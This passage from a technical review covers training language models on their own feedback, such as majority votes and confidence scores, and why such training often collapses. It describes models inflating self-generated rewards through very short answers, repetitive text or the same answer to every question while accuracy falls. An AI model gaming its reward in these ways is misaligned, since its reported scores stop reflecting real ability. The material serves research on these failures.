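This also helps explain how TTRL can do better than the votes it starts with. If the answer that won the first vote on each question kept winning until the model always gave it, the trained model would only match the original majority vote. But when He and colleagues applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a small set of competition problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 samples from the original model. Some winning answers must have changed during training, probably because updates on some questions changed the model's answers to others.

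### Why the starting model matters

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al.) compares confidence rewards on different starting models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after 20 training steps with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 → 58.3 | 64.9 → 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 → 62.1 | 86.0 → 82.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 → 62.1 | 83.6 → 86.4 |
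| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 → 57.1 | 88.3 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 → 63.0 | 26.5 → 74.2 |

Most of the base models improved, while the instruction-tuned model got worse on both tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to initial entropy. A base model spreads probability over many continuations, so sharpening can change a lot, but instruction tuning has already concentrated the probabilities. To test this, they took weighted averages of the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned models. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved during training, while one with 20% improved little or not at all.

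The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is only a tendency. Zhang and colleagues give detailed results for only one instruction-tuned model, and TTRL raised the average accuracy of another, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by about eight points on MATH-500.

Much of the improvement in base models may also come from formatting. Qwen2.5-3B gave a right answer in the required format on 260 MATH-500 problems before training and on 288 after 20 steps. Over the same steps, its total of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to format its answers properly but was not solving more problems.

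In some of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an untrained model reaches the right answer but keeps checking it until it runs out of space, without putting the answer in the required box. Sharpening makes the model stop sooner. This probably explains most of the jump on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which also seemed to have trouble finishing its answers before TTRL.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect. After one round of training, two of their models improved by more than the measured gap. The extra improvement came from the models following the answer format better, so the researchers did not count it as self-improvement.

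### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Rewards that contain no useful information about the answer pose a stronger challenge to self-feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
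| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from training with correct answers. This did not hold for most other model families. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct answers, and Llama models generally gained little or got worse with random rewards and rewards for wrong answers.

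In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO takes from PPO on how far a batch of samples can change a token's probability. Clipping can keep random rewards from cancelling out, even though any rollout is as likely to receive a reward as not. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would make it 1.08, so clipping never stops an upward push. But it does stop downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72, so on balance the token becomes more likely.

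Random rewards can therefore also sharpen a model by strengthening whatever it already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

Whether this helps depends on how the model already tends to solve problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run it. Shao, Li and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

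This habit explains only part of the improvement. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have increased overall accuracy from about 49% to 58%. That increase is less than half the gain from random rewards.

The gains may also come from contamination, meaning that the model saw some of the test questions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes such results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links specific layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. But it assumes that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked, which is part of what it needs to show.

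*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training questions do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This is evidence against contamination of those questions, but it doesn't show whether the model had seen the test questions.

The newer AIME questions provide some evidence for contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. The AIME 2025 questions postdate the models' training data, and there rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But the test has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer.

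### What is left for self-feedback?

Majority-vote rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27 points, only 5.7 points more than random rewards did and 3.0 points more than deliberately wrong labels did. The votes clearly don't account for the whole gain. These differences measure their contribution only roughly, though, because the same habits and formatting changes can affect every run.

Some of the improvement doesn't require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples before researchers claim it improves reasoning. The EMPO results on MMLU-Pro showed that such examples can account for most of an apparent gain.

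Shao, Li and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models and found that it reliably helped the Qwen models but often failed to help the others. But Zuo and colleagues had reported a large gain on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards generally don't help Llama models, so the votes probably contributed to that gain, though better formatting may have helped too.

The best evidence for a useful self-feedback signal comes from measurements taken before training. Song and colleagues measured the 17-point gap on sudoku by filtering answers from an unchanged model, so it can't be a side effect of GRPO. Huang, Block and colleagues also found that the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers to MATH questions than to its wrong ones. Self-feedback can therefore contain information about correctness, but these measurements don't show how much of it a training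 run uses.

### Does the model gain new abilities?

Researchers often try to answer this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each sample has probability q of being correct, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 32.5%, but its pass@64 is about 98%, because 64 attempts will usually include a right answer to the harder question too. If sharpening raises the first probability to 95% and cuts the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer answer the second question.

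Song and colleagues observed this pattern with Qwen-1.5 7B on GSM8K. Repeated rounds of self-improvement raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k. They suggest that the model fails to recognise rare but correct answers, so training removes them. They found the same loss of variety on MATH.

This weakness may not be specific to self-feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which RLVR, which rewards correct answers, also raised pass@1 without improving pass@k for larger k. In that study, RLVR mainly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

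He and colleagues interpret their TTRL result more optimistically. Because the trained model's single answers beat a vote among 1,024 of the original model's samples, they conclude that it can solve a broader range of problems. But a vote counts a problem as unsolved if another answer is more common, even when hundreds of the samples are right. To show that the model had gained new abilities, they would have to compare it with the original model's pass@1,024. In Lin and colleagues' study of individual problems, TTRL made models worse at far more problems than it taught them to solve, which also suggests caution.

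A high pass@k doesn't prove that the original model already knew how to solve a problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer about 99% of the time. Even where guessing is harder, the model may reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

A model can also become more useful without gaining new abilities. Someone who asks a question usually wants one good answer, and has no way to pick the right one out of 64. Huang, Block and colleagues see sharpening as a way to do a compute-heavy search once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question. If a single answer from the trained model is as good as the best of 50 from the original, each later question takes far less compute to answer. This holds even if the original model could already produce every correct answer, but a better prompt may sometimes achieve the same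 thing with less compute than training.

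## Why does training on self-feedback collapse?

The gains from sharpening often don't last. In a typical long run, the self-generated reward and true accuracy rise together at first, but then accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising. This collapse can leave a model far worse than it was before training.

The theorem about repeated majority votes can't explain such a fall by itself, since it would leave the model as accurate as its original majority votes, which are usually more accurate than its single answers. To end up below its starting accuracy, the model must also stop giving some right answers that it used to give.

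### Rise and fall

To test how regularly this happens, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems released with *DAPO*, once with a reward based on majority vote and once with a reward based on the correct answers. Both runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, 64 questions per step and no KL penalty. They evaluated the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, sampling 32 answers per problem.

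Early in training, the majority-vote run matched or beat the run trained with correct answers on all three tests. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell. Its reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward an answer key would give them, also fell.

Reward accuracy can drop even if the votes get no worse, because growing agreement removes lucky hits, which are wrong answers that correctly go unrewarded only because they differ from a wrong winning answer. Suppose a wrong answer wins with three of eight rollouts and the other five are wrong in different ways. Those five correctly get no reward, so reward accuracy is 62.5%. Once training has made all eight rollouts give the winning answer, reward accuracy is zero.

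He and colleagues tested whether poor settings caused the collapse. For each of five rewards, they tuned the sampling temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), the mini-batch size for each parameter update, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. The rewards were majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the probability of the whole answer.

Some of these settings strongly affected how soon the model collapsed. With a mini-batch of one, the model is updated many times on rewards from an older version of itself, and with the majority-vote reward it collapsed within 20 steps. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data, about 270 steps. More rollouts make a vote more reliable, so random voting errors can't be the main cause. He et al.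 suggest that more rollouts also push the model harder towards the winning answer. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

The model got worse under nearly every setting. When the researchers combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, it still collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of these rewards rather than an engineering problem.

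The evidence suggests that collapse is usual but not inevitable. In the same experiments, training on self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse. With majority votes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training, while Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The DeepSeek model is small, but it had already learned from the reasoning of a much larger one. The runs that did not collapse might still have done so with more training.

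### How the reward formula shapes the failure

The five rewards failed in different ways, and their formulas explain much of the difference.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every added token, as does the sum of their log-probabilities. A model can raise this reward much more easily by leaving out the working than by solving the problem better, and in the experiments by He and colleagues, the answers did become very short.

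Rewards based on token entropy and log-probability averaged over the answer led to repetition instead. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. Suppose a 400-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then adds 400 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.02, the average for the whole answer falls to 0.26, although the solution is no better.

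Neither trick raises a majority-vote reward, which depends only on the final answer. The model can increase it only by giving the same answer more often. Accuracy declined more slowly with this reward and with self-certainty than with the other three. He et al. think the decline is slower with self-certainty because it rewards distance from a uniform distribution and doesn't directly raise the probability of the chosen tokens. But self-certainty also brought little improvement in their tests with different numbers of rollouts.

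### Collapse in programming

A reward that is fairly stable in mathematics may not be stable elsewhere. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, using four averaged confidence rewards and, for comparison, GRPO with real test cases. The table shows how the models' answers had changed by step 100.

| Measure | Early in training | Four confidence rewards | GRPO with test cases |
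|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

Tokens associated with reasoning also became less than half as frequent, which fits the earlier explanation that cutting uncertain parts of the reasoning raises average confidence.

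At first this did no harm. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on token entropy reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for GRPO at step 100, a difference of only about three of the 279 problems. But accuracy then declined or levelled off with every confidence reward. Self-certainty did worst, falling from a peak of 15.2% around step 50 to 9.3% by step 200, while the other three ended between 13.3% and 13.9%.

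With the other three rewards, the models' answers apparently shrank at first and then grew until they approached the token limit. By steps 150 to 170, these models were writing about 8,000 tokens per answer, close to the limit of 8,192, with entropy near zero. In runs with 8 or 12 rollouts per question instead of 16, the answers were still short at the end, so the outcome also depends on the number of rollouts.

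Jin and colleagues also checked whether confidence still separated right programs from wrong ones. Training on self-certainty made the model more confident in both and narrowed the gap between them, weakening the relationship that had made confidence useful as a reward. The GRPO model's confidence predicted correctness better on all four measures.

Some of the damage was hard to undo. Switching from self-certainty to GRPO with test cases at step 50 brought the model to 15.1% within 40 steps, about as good as using GRPO from the start, but switching at step 105 brought it to only 12.0%. The model trained on token entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% after a switch at step 105.

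The same study found falling answer lengths in Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

### One answer to every question

A model trained with an agreement reward can collapse to the point of giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* when they used Self-Rewarded Training, their majority-vote method, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with 16 questions per step.

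Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The method's KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, didn't prevent this.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, the original model started a sensible derivation that would have led to 8. The trained model wrote "espionage", followed by a boxed 1. The text before its answers was close to random, so its tokens were unpredictable even though its answers always agreed. Confidence rewards, by contrast, tend to produce text that is predictable from one token to the next.

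Giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy under this reward. For any one question, the average reward is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, which can't exceed 1. Suppose that on every question, one model gives the right answer in 70% of its rollouts, while another model always answers "1". The first model earns an average reward of 0.7, and the second earns the maximum. With an answer key, the second model would earn a reward only on questions whose answer is "1".

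A model that always gave the correct answer would earn the same maximum reward as one that always gave a constant answer. But Shafayat and colleagues argue that training will tend towards the constant answer when it is easier to learn than solving the problems. Once all the rollouts agree, every GRPO advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the model's answer.

This would also explain why training collapses more readily on harder questions. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy under Self-Rewarded Training collapsed only after more than two passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and newer model, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the share of questions on which the majority is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

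In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base also learned from majority votes and eventually answered 1 to nearly every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The remaining correct answers came from the roughly 2.4% of questions whose answer was 1.

Training on a small set of questions is usually safer, but it can fail too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Almost all of the model's majority votes were wrong from the start. Its answers came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

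### The self-confirming loop

Under majority voting, a wrong answer that wins one round tends to win the next by a larger margin. Confidence rewards have a similar problem, because a confident error earns more than a correct answer the model is unsure of.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, propose three measures of this bias:

- Reward noise magnitude measures how large the errors in the self-reward are.
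- Policy-reward coupling measures how closely the reward is tied to the model's own preferences.
- Over-reward skew measures whether the errors mostly give answers too much reward or too little.

Measuring the size of the reward errors isn't enough, because they can shift towards over-reward without growing. Suppose rewards come from a majority vote, and five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer while three give the right one. All eight rewards are incorrect, with five too high and three too low. If training then makes all eight rollouts give the wrong answer, all eight rewards are still incorrect, but now every one is too high. Tan and colleagues found that strong coupling amplifies errors the model is confident about and causes this kind of drift towards over-reward.

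*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. It compares GRPO runs that used correct answers, majority-vote labels, or majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With ordinary majority voting, the model improved early and then declined rapidly, and the labels became steadily less accurate before the sharpest fall. Training remained stable when the wrong labels were removed.

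The test is useful for diagnosis, but removing wrong labels requires an answer key. Filtering out these labels also tends to remove difficult questions, where votes are most often wrong, so the easier training data may account for some of the added stability.

#### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

Models often improve, rather than collapse, while many of their labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) attributes this to all questions sharing the same model parameters, so that training on one question changes the answers to others. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

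If the errors on different questions are unrelated, they largely cancel out in a big enough batch, so a wrong label does little damage unless errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction. Wilson measured the updates in five models and found that the errors of majority voting were as unrelated across questions as those of random rewards. Apart from measurement noise, the overall update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers.

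This agreement held at every checkpoint Wilson examined, though training with correct answers still finished ahead. The agreement can explain the rise better than the fall. A run may start to collapse when the same wrong answer, such as 1, begins to win on many questions. Those errors would no longer cancel out, because they would all make the same answer more likely. This would also explain how the model loses right answers, which the theorem about individual questions doesn't predict. But it remains an inference, because Wilson's measurements showed no such alignment.

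### When the model also writes the questions

Some methods also have the model write its own training questions. R-Zero (2025) starts with two copies of the same model, a questioner and a solver, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each question several times. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the answers agree, since a question that splits the votes is probably neither too easy nor too hard. It loses some reward for repetitive questions. The solver then trains with a majority-vote reward on questions with 30% to 80% agreement.

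But a question can also split the votes because it makes no sense. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that R-Zero produced more and more questions with missing conditions, contradictions or unclear definitions. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter were valid, so the filter made the problem worse.

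To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model trained with the repaired questions averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5% for the model trained with the invalid ones. The untrained model scored 46.2%, so training with the invalid questions barely improved its performance.

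R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. The five most common problem types made up 17% of the solver's training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises groups of questions with similar wording, but the questioner could avoid much of the penalty by rephrasing a problem or changing its numbers. In round five, the penalty's grouping method split the most common problem type into 22 groups.

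The majority answers that R-Zero used as labels also became unreliable, and by round ten they were right for only 2.1% of valid questions. The solver's average score peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 34.6% by round ten, well below the untrained model's score.

#### R-Quest

Li and colleagues propose a revised method called R-Quest, which adds checks for validity and repetition. Before the rounds begin, the solver learns to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. During training, it tries each new question nine times, and the questioner receives a negative reward if more than half of the responses are "INVALID".

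A frozen copy of the original model detects repetition by comparing each new question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them is essentially the same problem, the question earns no reward. When 10% of the other questions are of the same type, a new question has about a 43% chance of passing, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. When 30% are of the same type, the chance falls to 6%.

R-Quest scored above R-Zero's best in each of ten rounds and reached its own highest score, 51.9%, in round ten. In that round, its majority answers were right for 54.7% of valid questions. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined more gradually and stayed above the untrained model's score without the repetition check.

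However, R-Quest doesn't rely purely on self-feedback. The solver learned to recognise invalid questions from examples supplied by GPT-5.6-Sol, and it kept training on some of them in every round. The model then generates its own feedback, but it applies a standard it first learned from a stronger model.

### Differences from other training failures

Reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward comes from an answer key or a software test. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes many such failures. For example, a policy's entropy may collapse, or the software that generates rollouts may compute different probabilities from the software that trains on them. In one case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so this pattern isn't unique to self-feedback. A developer can fix a faulty checking program, but a self-generated reward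 keeps changing with the policy.

Comparison runs help separate the two problems. In experiments by He and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues, the same model didn't collapse on the same questions when the reward came from correct answers. When Jin and colleagues trained on each batch of rollouts for three passes instead of one, GRPO with test cases improved to 17.7%, while the model trained on token entropy fell to 8.3%. The GRPO run also had a looser clipping limit, so the comparison isn't exact.

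Correct rewards don't fully prevent misplaced confidence either. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked entropy at the most important tokens during GRPO training with rewards based on correct answers. Entropy fell faster in wrong rollouts than in right ones, and by the end of training the model was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. An answer key still gives those wrong rollouts no reward, but a confidence reward would give them the highest rewards, so the same tendency could strengthen the self-confirming loop.

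The term "model collapse" also describes what can happen when models learn from text that earlier models generated, for example during pretraining. Each new model imitates a sample of the previous model's output, and unusual material that the sample misses can disappear over several generations, even when training uses no reward.

Shafayat and colleagues say it is still unclear how far findings about training on generated text apply to reinforcement learning, which doesn't simply imitate that text. They used existing problems throughout, and their model still collapsed because giving the same answer to every problem earned the highest reward. R-Zero is closer to training on generated data, because each round's questions come from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. Its problems become less varied, much as generated text loses unusual material, and its solver also learns from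 votes that are wrong increasingly often.

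## What delays or prevents collapse?

Collapse comes from a loop in which the model's answers determine the reward and the reward changes the answers. Remedies can limit how long the loop runs, make the reward harder to inflate, or take the reward from something other than the model being trained. Several remedies clearly delay collapse, but few researchers have trained long enough to show that any of them prevents it.

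### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. This requires some labelled questions, because the self-generated reward keeps rising even when accuracy falls. The set can be fairly small. With 200 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about three percentage points, which would make a ten-point fall easy to notice but the exact peak hard to find.

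The checks have to be frequent. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor, validation accuracy fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80. Average self-certainty, which Intuitor uses as the reward, rose from 55.03 to 61.54 over the same steps, so the collapse could not be detected from the reward.

Early stopping doesn't change the reward, so the training signal is still self-feedback. But people supply the standard for choosing which version of the model to keep.

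### A stronger KL penalty

In experiments by He and colleagues, a KL penalty with the usual coefficient of 0.005 only briefly delayed collapse in majority-vote runs. The same penalty prevented collapse in their self-certainty runs, but not in Lu and colleagues' Intuitor run, which also used self-certainty. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high, which may explain the difference.

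By the earlier formula for majority voting, the penalty would have to be far stronger than usual to prevent collapse. Even with a fixed reference model and β = 0.5, a hundred times the usual value, the probability of a winning answer would rise from 40% to 83% under the best policy. A penalty that strong would also hold back correct answers as much as wrong ones.

GRPO also weakens the penalty relative to the reward as training goes on. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites earlier work by Vojnovic and Yun on this effect. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not scale the penalty. The standard deviation falls from 0.48 when five of eight rollouts agree to 0.33 when seven agree. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies the reward, so the penalty has less influence as the answers converge.

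### Training on few questions

Limiting the number of training questions works better. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random subsets of the DAPO problems, from 32 questions up to 16,384. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-question runs with three random seeds, the 32-question runs never collapsed and the 512-question runs always did.

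Each run processed 19,200 questions, counting repeats. That is 600 passes through the smallest set but only about one through the largest, so repetition can't be the cause of collapse.

He et al. suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model locally, making it more confident in its answers to a few particular questions without changing how it generally solves problems. They suggest that a large dataset requires changes that work across many questions, and that these alter the whole policy. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 questions, and about twice that with 512.

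This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The divergence is an average over each run's own training questions, so it doesn't show how much the model changed elsewhere. The change can't have been purely local, since training on 32 questions whose majority votes were almost all wrong still improved scores on other tests. A simpler explanation may be that the run avoided collapse partly because its training signal ran out. With 32 questions, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts that all agree.

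#### Shared parameters

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more detailed explanation using a mathematical model in which some parameters affect only one question, while a shared parameter pushes the answers to all questions in the same direction. In a language model, the shared parameter could be a preference for a particular number. When there are many questions, each question-specific parameter gets only a small share of the training, but the shared parameter is trained on all of them.

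Collapse is less likely if the model quickly settles on an answer to each question individually, because a small push toward the same answer on all questions then changes little. With many questions, the model stays undecided for longer, and the shared push has time to grow until every question gets the same answer. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three samples per question, a question amplifies the push while each answer has a probability between 21% and 79%.

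In simulations of this model, collapse became likely above a sharp threshold, which was about 536 questions with one choice of settings. Its closeness to the 512 questions in the language-model experiment is a coincidence, because changing the strength of the shared parameter moved the threshold to anywhere from 60 to 8,740 questions.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum, using majority votes as the training signal. The model often ended up giving the same answer to every input. He then built a version that subtracts its output for the swapped groups from its output for the original ones, which cancels any shift common to all inputs. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when he added a shared shift back in.

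The experiment is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse to a single answer, and it supports the earlier suggestion that wrong votes do most harm when they all favour the same answer. However, its network is very different from a language model. The experiment also shows that a remedy that targets only the symptom can still fail. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across questions, which stopped the network from always giving the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the sums.

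#### Training on the test questions

Test-time training uses small datasets by design. He et al. compared training on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 with training on the full DAPO set, using 40 questions per step in both runs. The AMC run improved and then stayed level on both AMC and AIME 2024, while the DAPO run rose and fell as usual. But a small dataset does not always prevent collapse. The run on 30 AIME 2025 questions ended with zero accuracy. Training on a small dataset may preserve the model's other abilities even when its answers to the training questions get worse.

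### Rewarding rare answers and penalising weak majorities

Another approach is to change the reward so that the policy keeps producing varied answers. Hwang and Hwang studied a bonus for rare answers and worked out how large it must be. They define collapse differently, as one answer making up nearly all the samples for a question, whether or not that answer is correct.

The minimum size of the bonus can be calculated from a group in which all but one rollout agree. Suppose the bonus is a coefficient c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group. With 64 rollouts, the one that disagrees gets a bonus of about 4.16c, while each of the other 63 gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus of about 0.02c. The one that disagrees has the higher reward once c exceeds about 0.24. For a group of G rollouts, c must be greater than 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.51 for a group of eight. If the training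 code adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, c must be two to three times larger. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the answers converge but not whether they do.

When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with TTRL on MATH-500, adding the bonus before the division kept the model from concentrating on one answer and preserved more correct answers among its samples. Compared with ordinary TTRL, pass@32 rose but pass@1 fell, because a model that spreads its samples over several answers gives the best one less often.

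Hwang and Hwang also prove that methods which treat all answers alike preserve the order of their probabilities. Such a method can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority answer, so picking it out would still require another method.

EVOL-RL (2025) combines majority voting with a reward for novelty. Among rollouts that reach the majority answer, those whose reasoning differs most from the others receive a higher reward. Unlike plain majority voting, this encourages the model to keep several ways of reaching an answer. But the vote still determines which answer counts as correct, so training can reinforce a wrong answer that most rollouts share, along with more varied reasoning for it.

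RESTRAIN's penalty on weak majorities should reduce the damage from close votes early in training, but it helps less once a wrong answer has a large majority.

#### Combining rewards

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder and colleagues (2026) train with more than one internal reward and describe their framework as free of collapse. Combining rewards makes sense because different rewards fail in different ways. For example, the model that answered 1 to everything wrote near-random text, which would have scored badly on confidence.

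Combining rewards prevents only the exploits that don't work on all of them. A policy could still learn to produce short, predictable text that always ends in the same answer, because such text would score well on both confidence and agreement.

### Selective Internal Feedback

Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which Lu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, tries to make a confidence reward harder to inflate. A few extremely confident passages can raise a rollout's average self-certainty even if the model is unsure of the rest. SIF therefore compares rollouts at several levels of confidence and uses two rounds of voting:

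1. The method sorts the tokens of each rollout from the most to the least certain.
2. It places ten windows of 100 tokens along this ranking and averages the self-certainty in each.
3. It compares every pair of rollouts for the same question. One rollout beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

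With eight rollouts, a winner must beat at least six of the other seven. Often no rollout does, and the method then skips the question. It also ignores rollouts shorter than 550 tokens.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 tests after one pass through MATH. It includes both the final and the best version of SIF, but only the saved version with the best validation accuracy for each of the other methods.

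| Model | Intuitor | TTRL | SIF, final | SIF, best | GRPO with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.91 | 27.07 | 26.17 | 26.89 | 27.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.48 | 35.56 | 39.19 | 39.09 | 36.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.46 | 43.72 | 45.29 | 46.61 | 43.81 |

The final SIF models beat the best Intuitor models in all three cases, even though SIF used no labels to choose when to stop. SIF also beat GRPO with correct answers on the two Qwen models, but did worse than both GRPO and TTRL on the Llama model.

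Lu and colleagues tested whether simpler changes would work as well as SIF. Giving a reward of 1 to the two rollouts with the highest average self-certainty raised Qwen3-1.7B to 75.89% on MATH at step 20, but accuracy fell to 6.14% by the end of training. Randomly discarding 40% of the rollouts while keeping Intuitor's reward left a final accuracy of 15.14%. In a separate comparison, adding only the length limit to Intuitor raised its final accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for SIF. The voting therefore seems to matter, not just the binary reward or the smaller amount of data.

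But these runs lasted only 115 steps, and SIF showed signs of decline even in that time. The accuracy of its training rollouts fell from 75.20% in the middle of one run to 71.09% at the end, though Intuitor's fell much further, from 68.55% to 24.61%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the final SIF model was also more than a point below the best one. SIF clearly slows the deterioration, but these results don't show that SIF stops it.

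### Separating the grader from the learner

The remedies so far leave the same model in charge of both the answers and the reward. Others weaken that connection.

Co-rewarding has two versions. The first asks the model the same question in different words and uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other. The second uses the majority answer from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. If the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each step, it needs about 70 steps to cover half the distance to a fixed target. A bad habit that suddenly appears in the policy therefore takes a while to affect the labels, but it eventually does if it lasts.

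In CoVerRL, a single model alternates between generating solutions and verifying them. Majority votes supply labels for training the verifier, which then helps filter out answers that are popular but wrong. This can help if mistakes are easier to recognise than to avoid, as in the earlier Countdown experiment. But because the verifier starts by learning from the votes, it can also learn their errors.

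#### Co-RL

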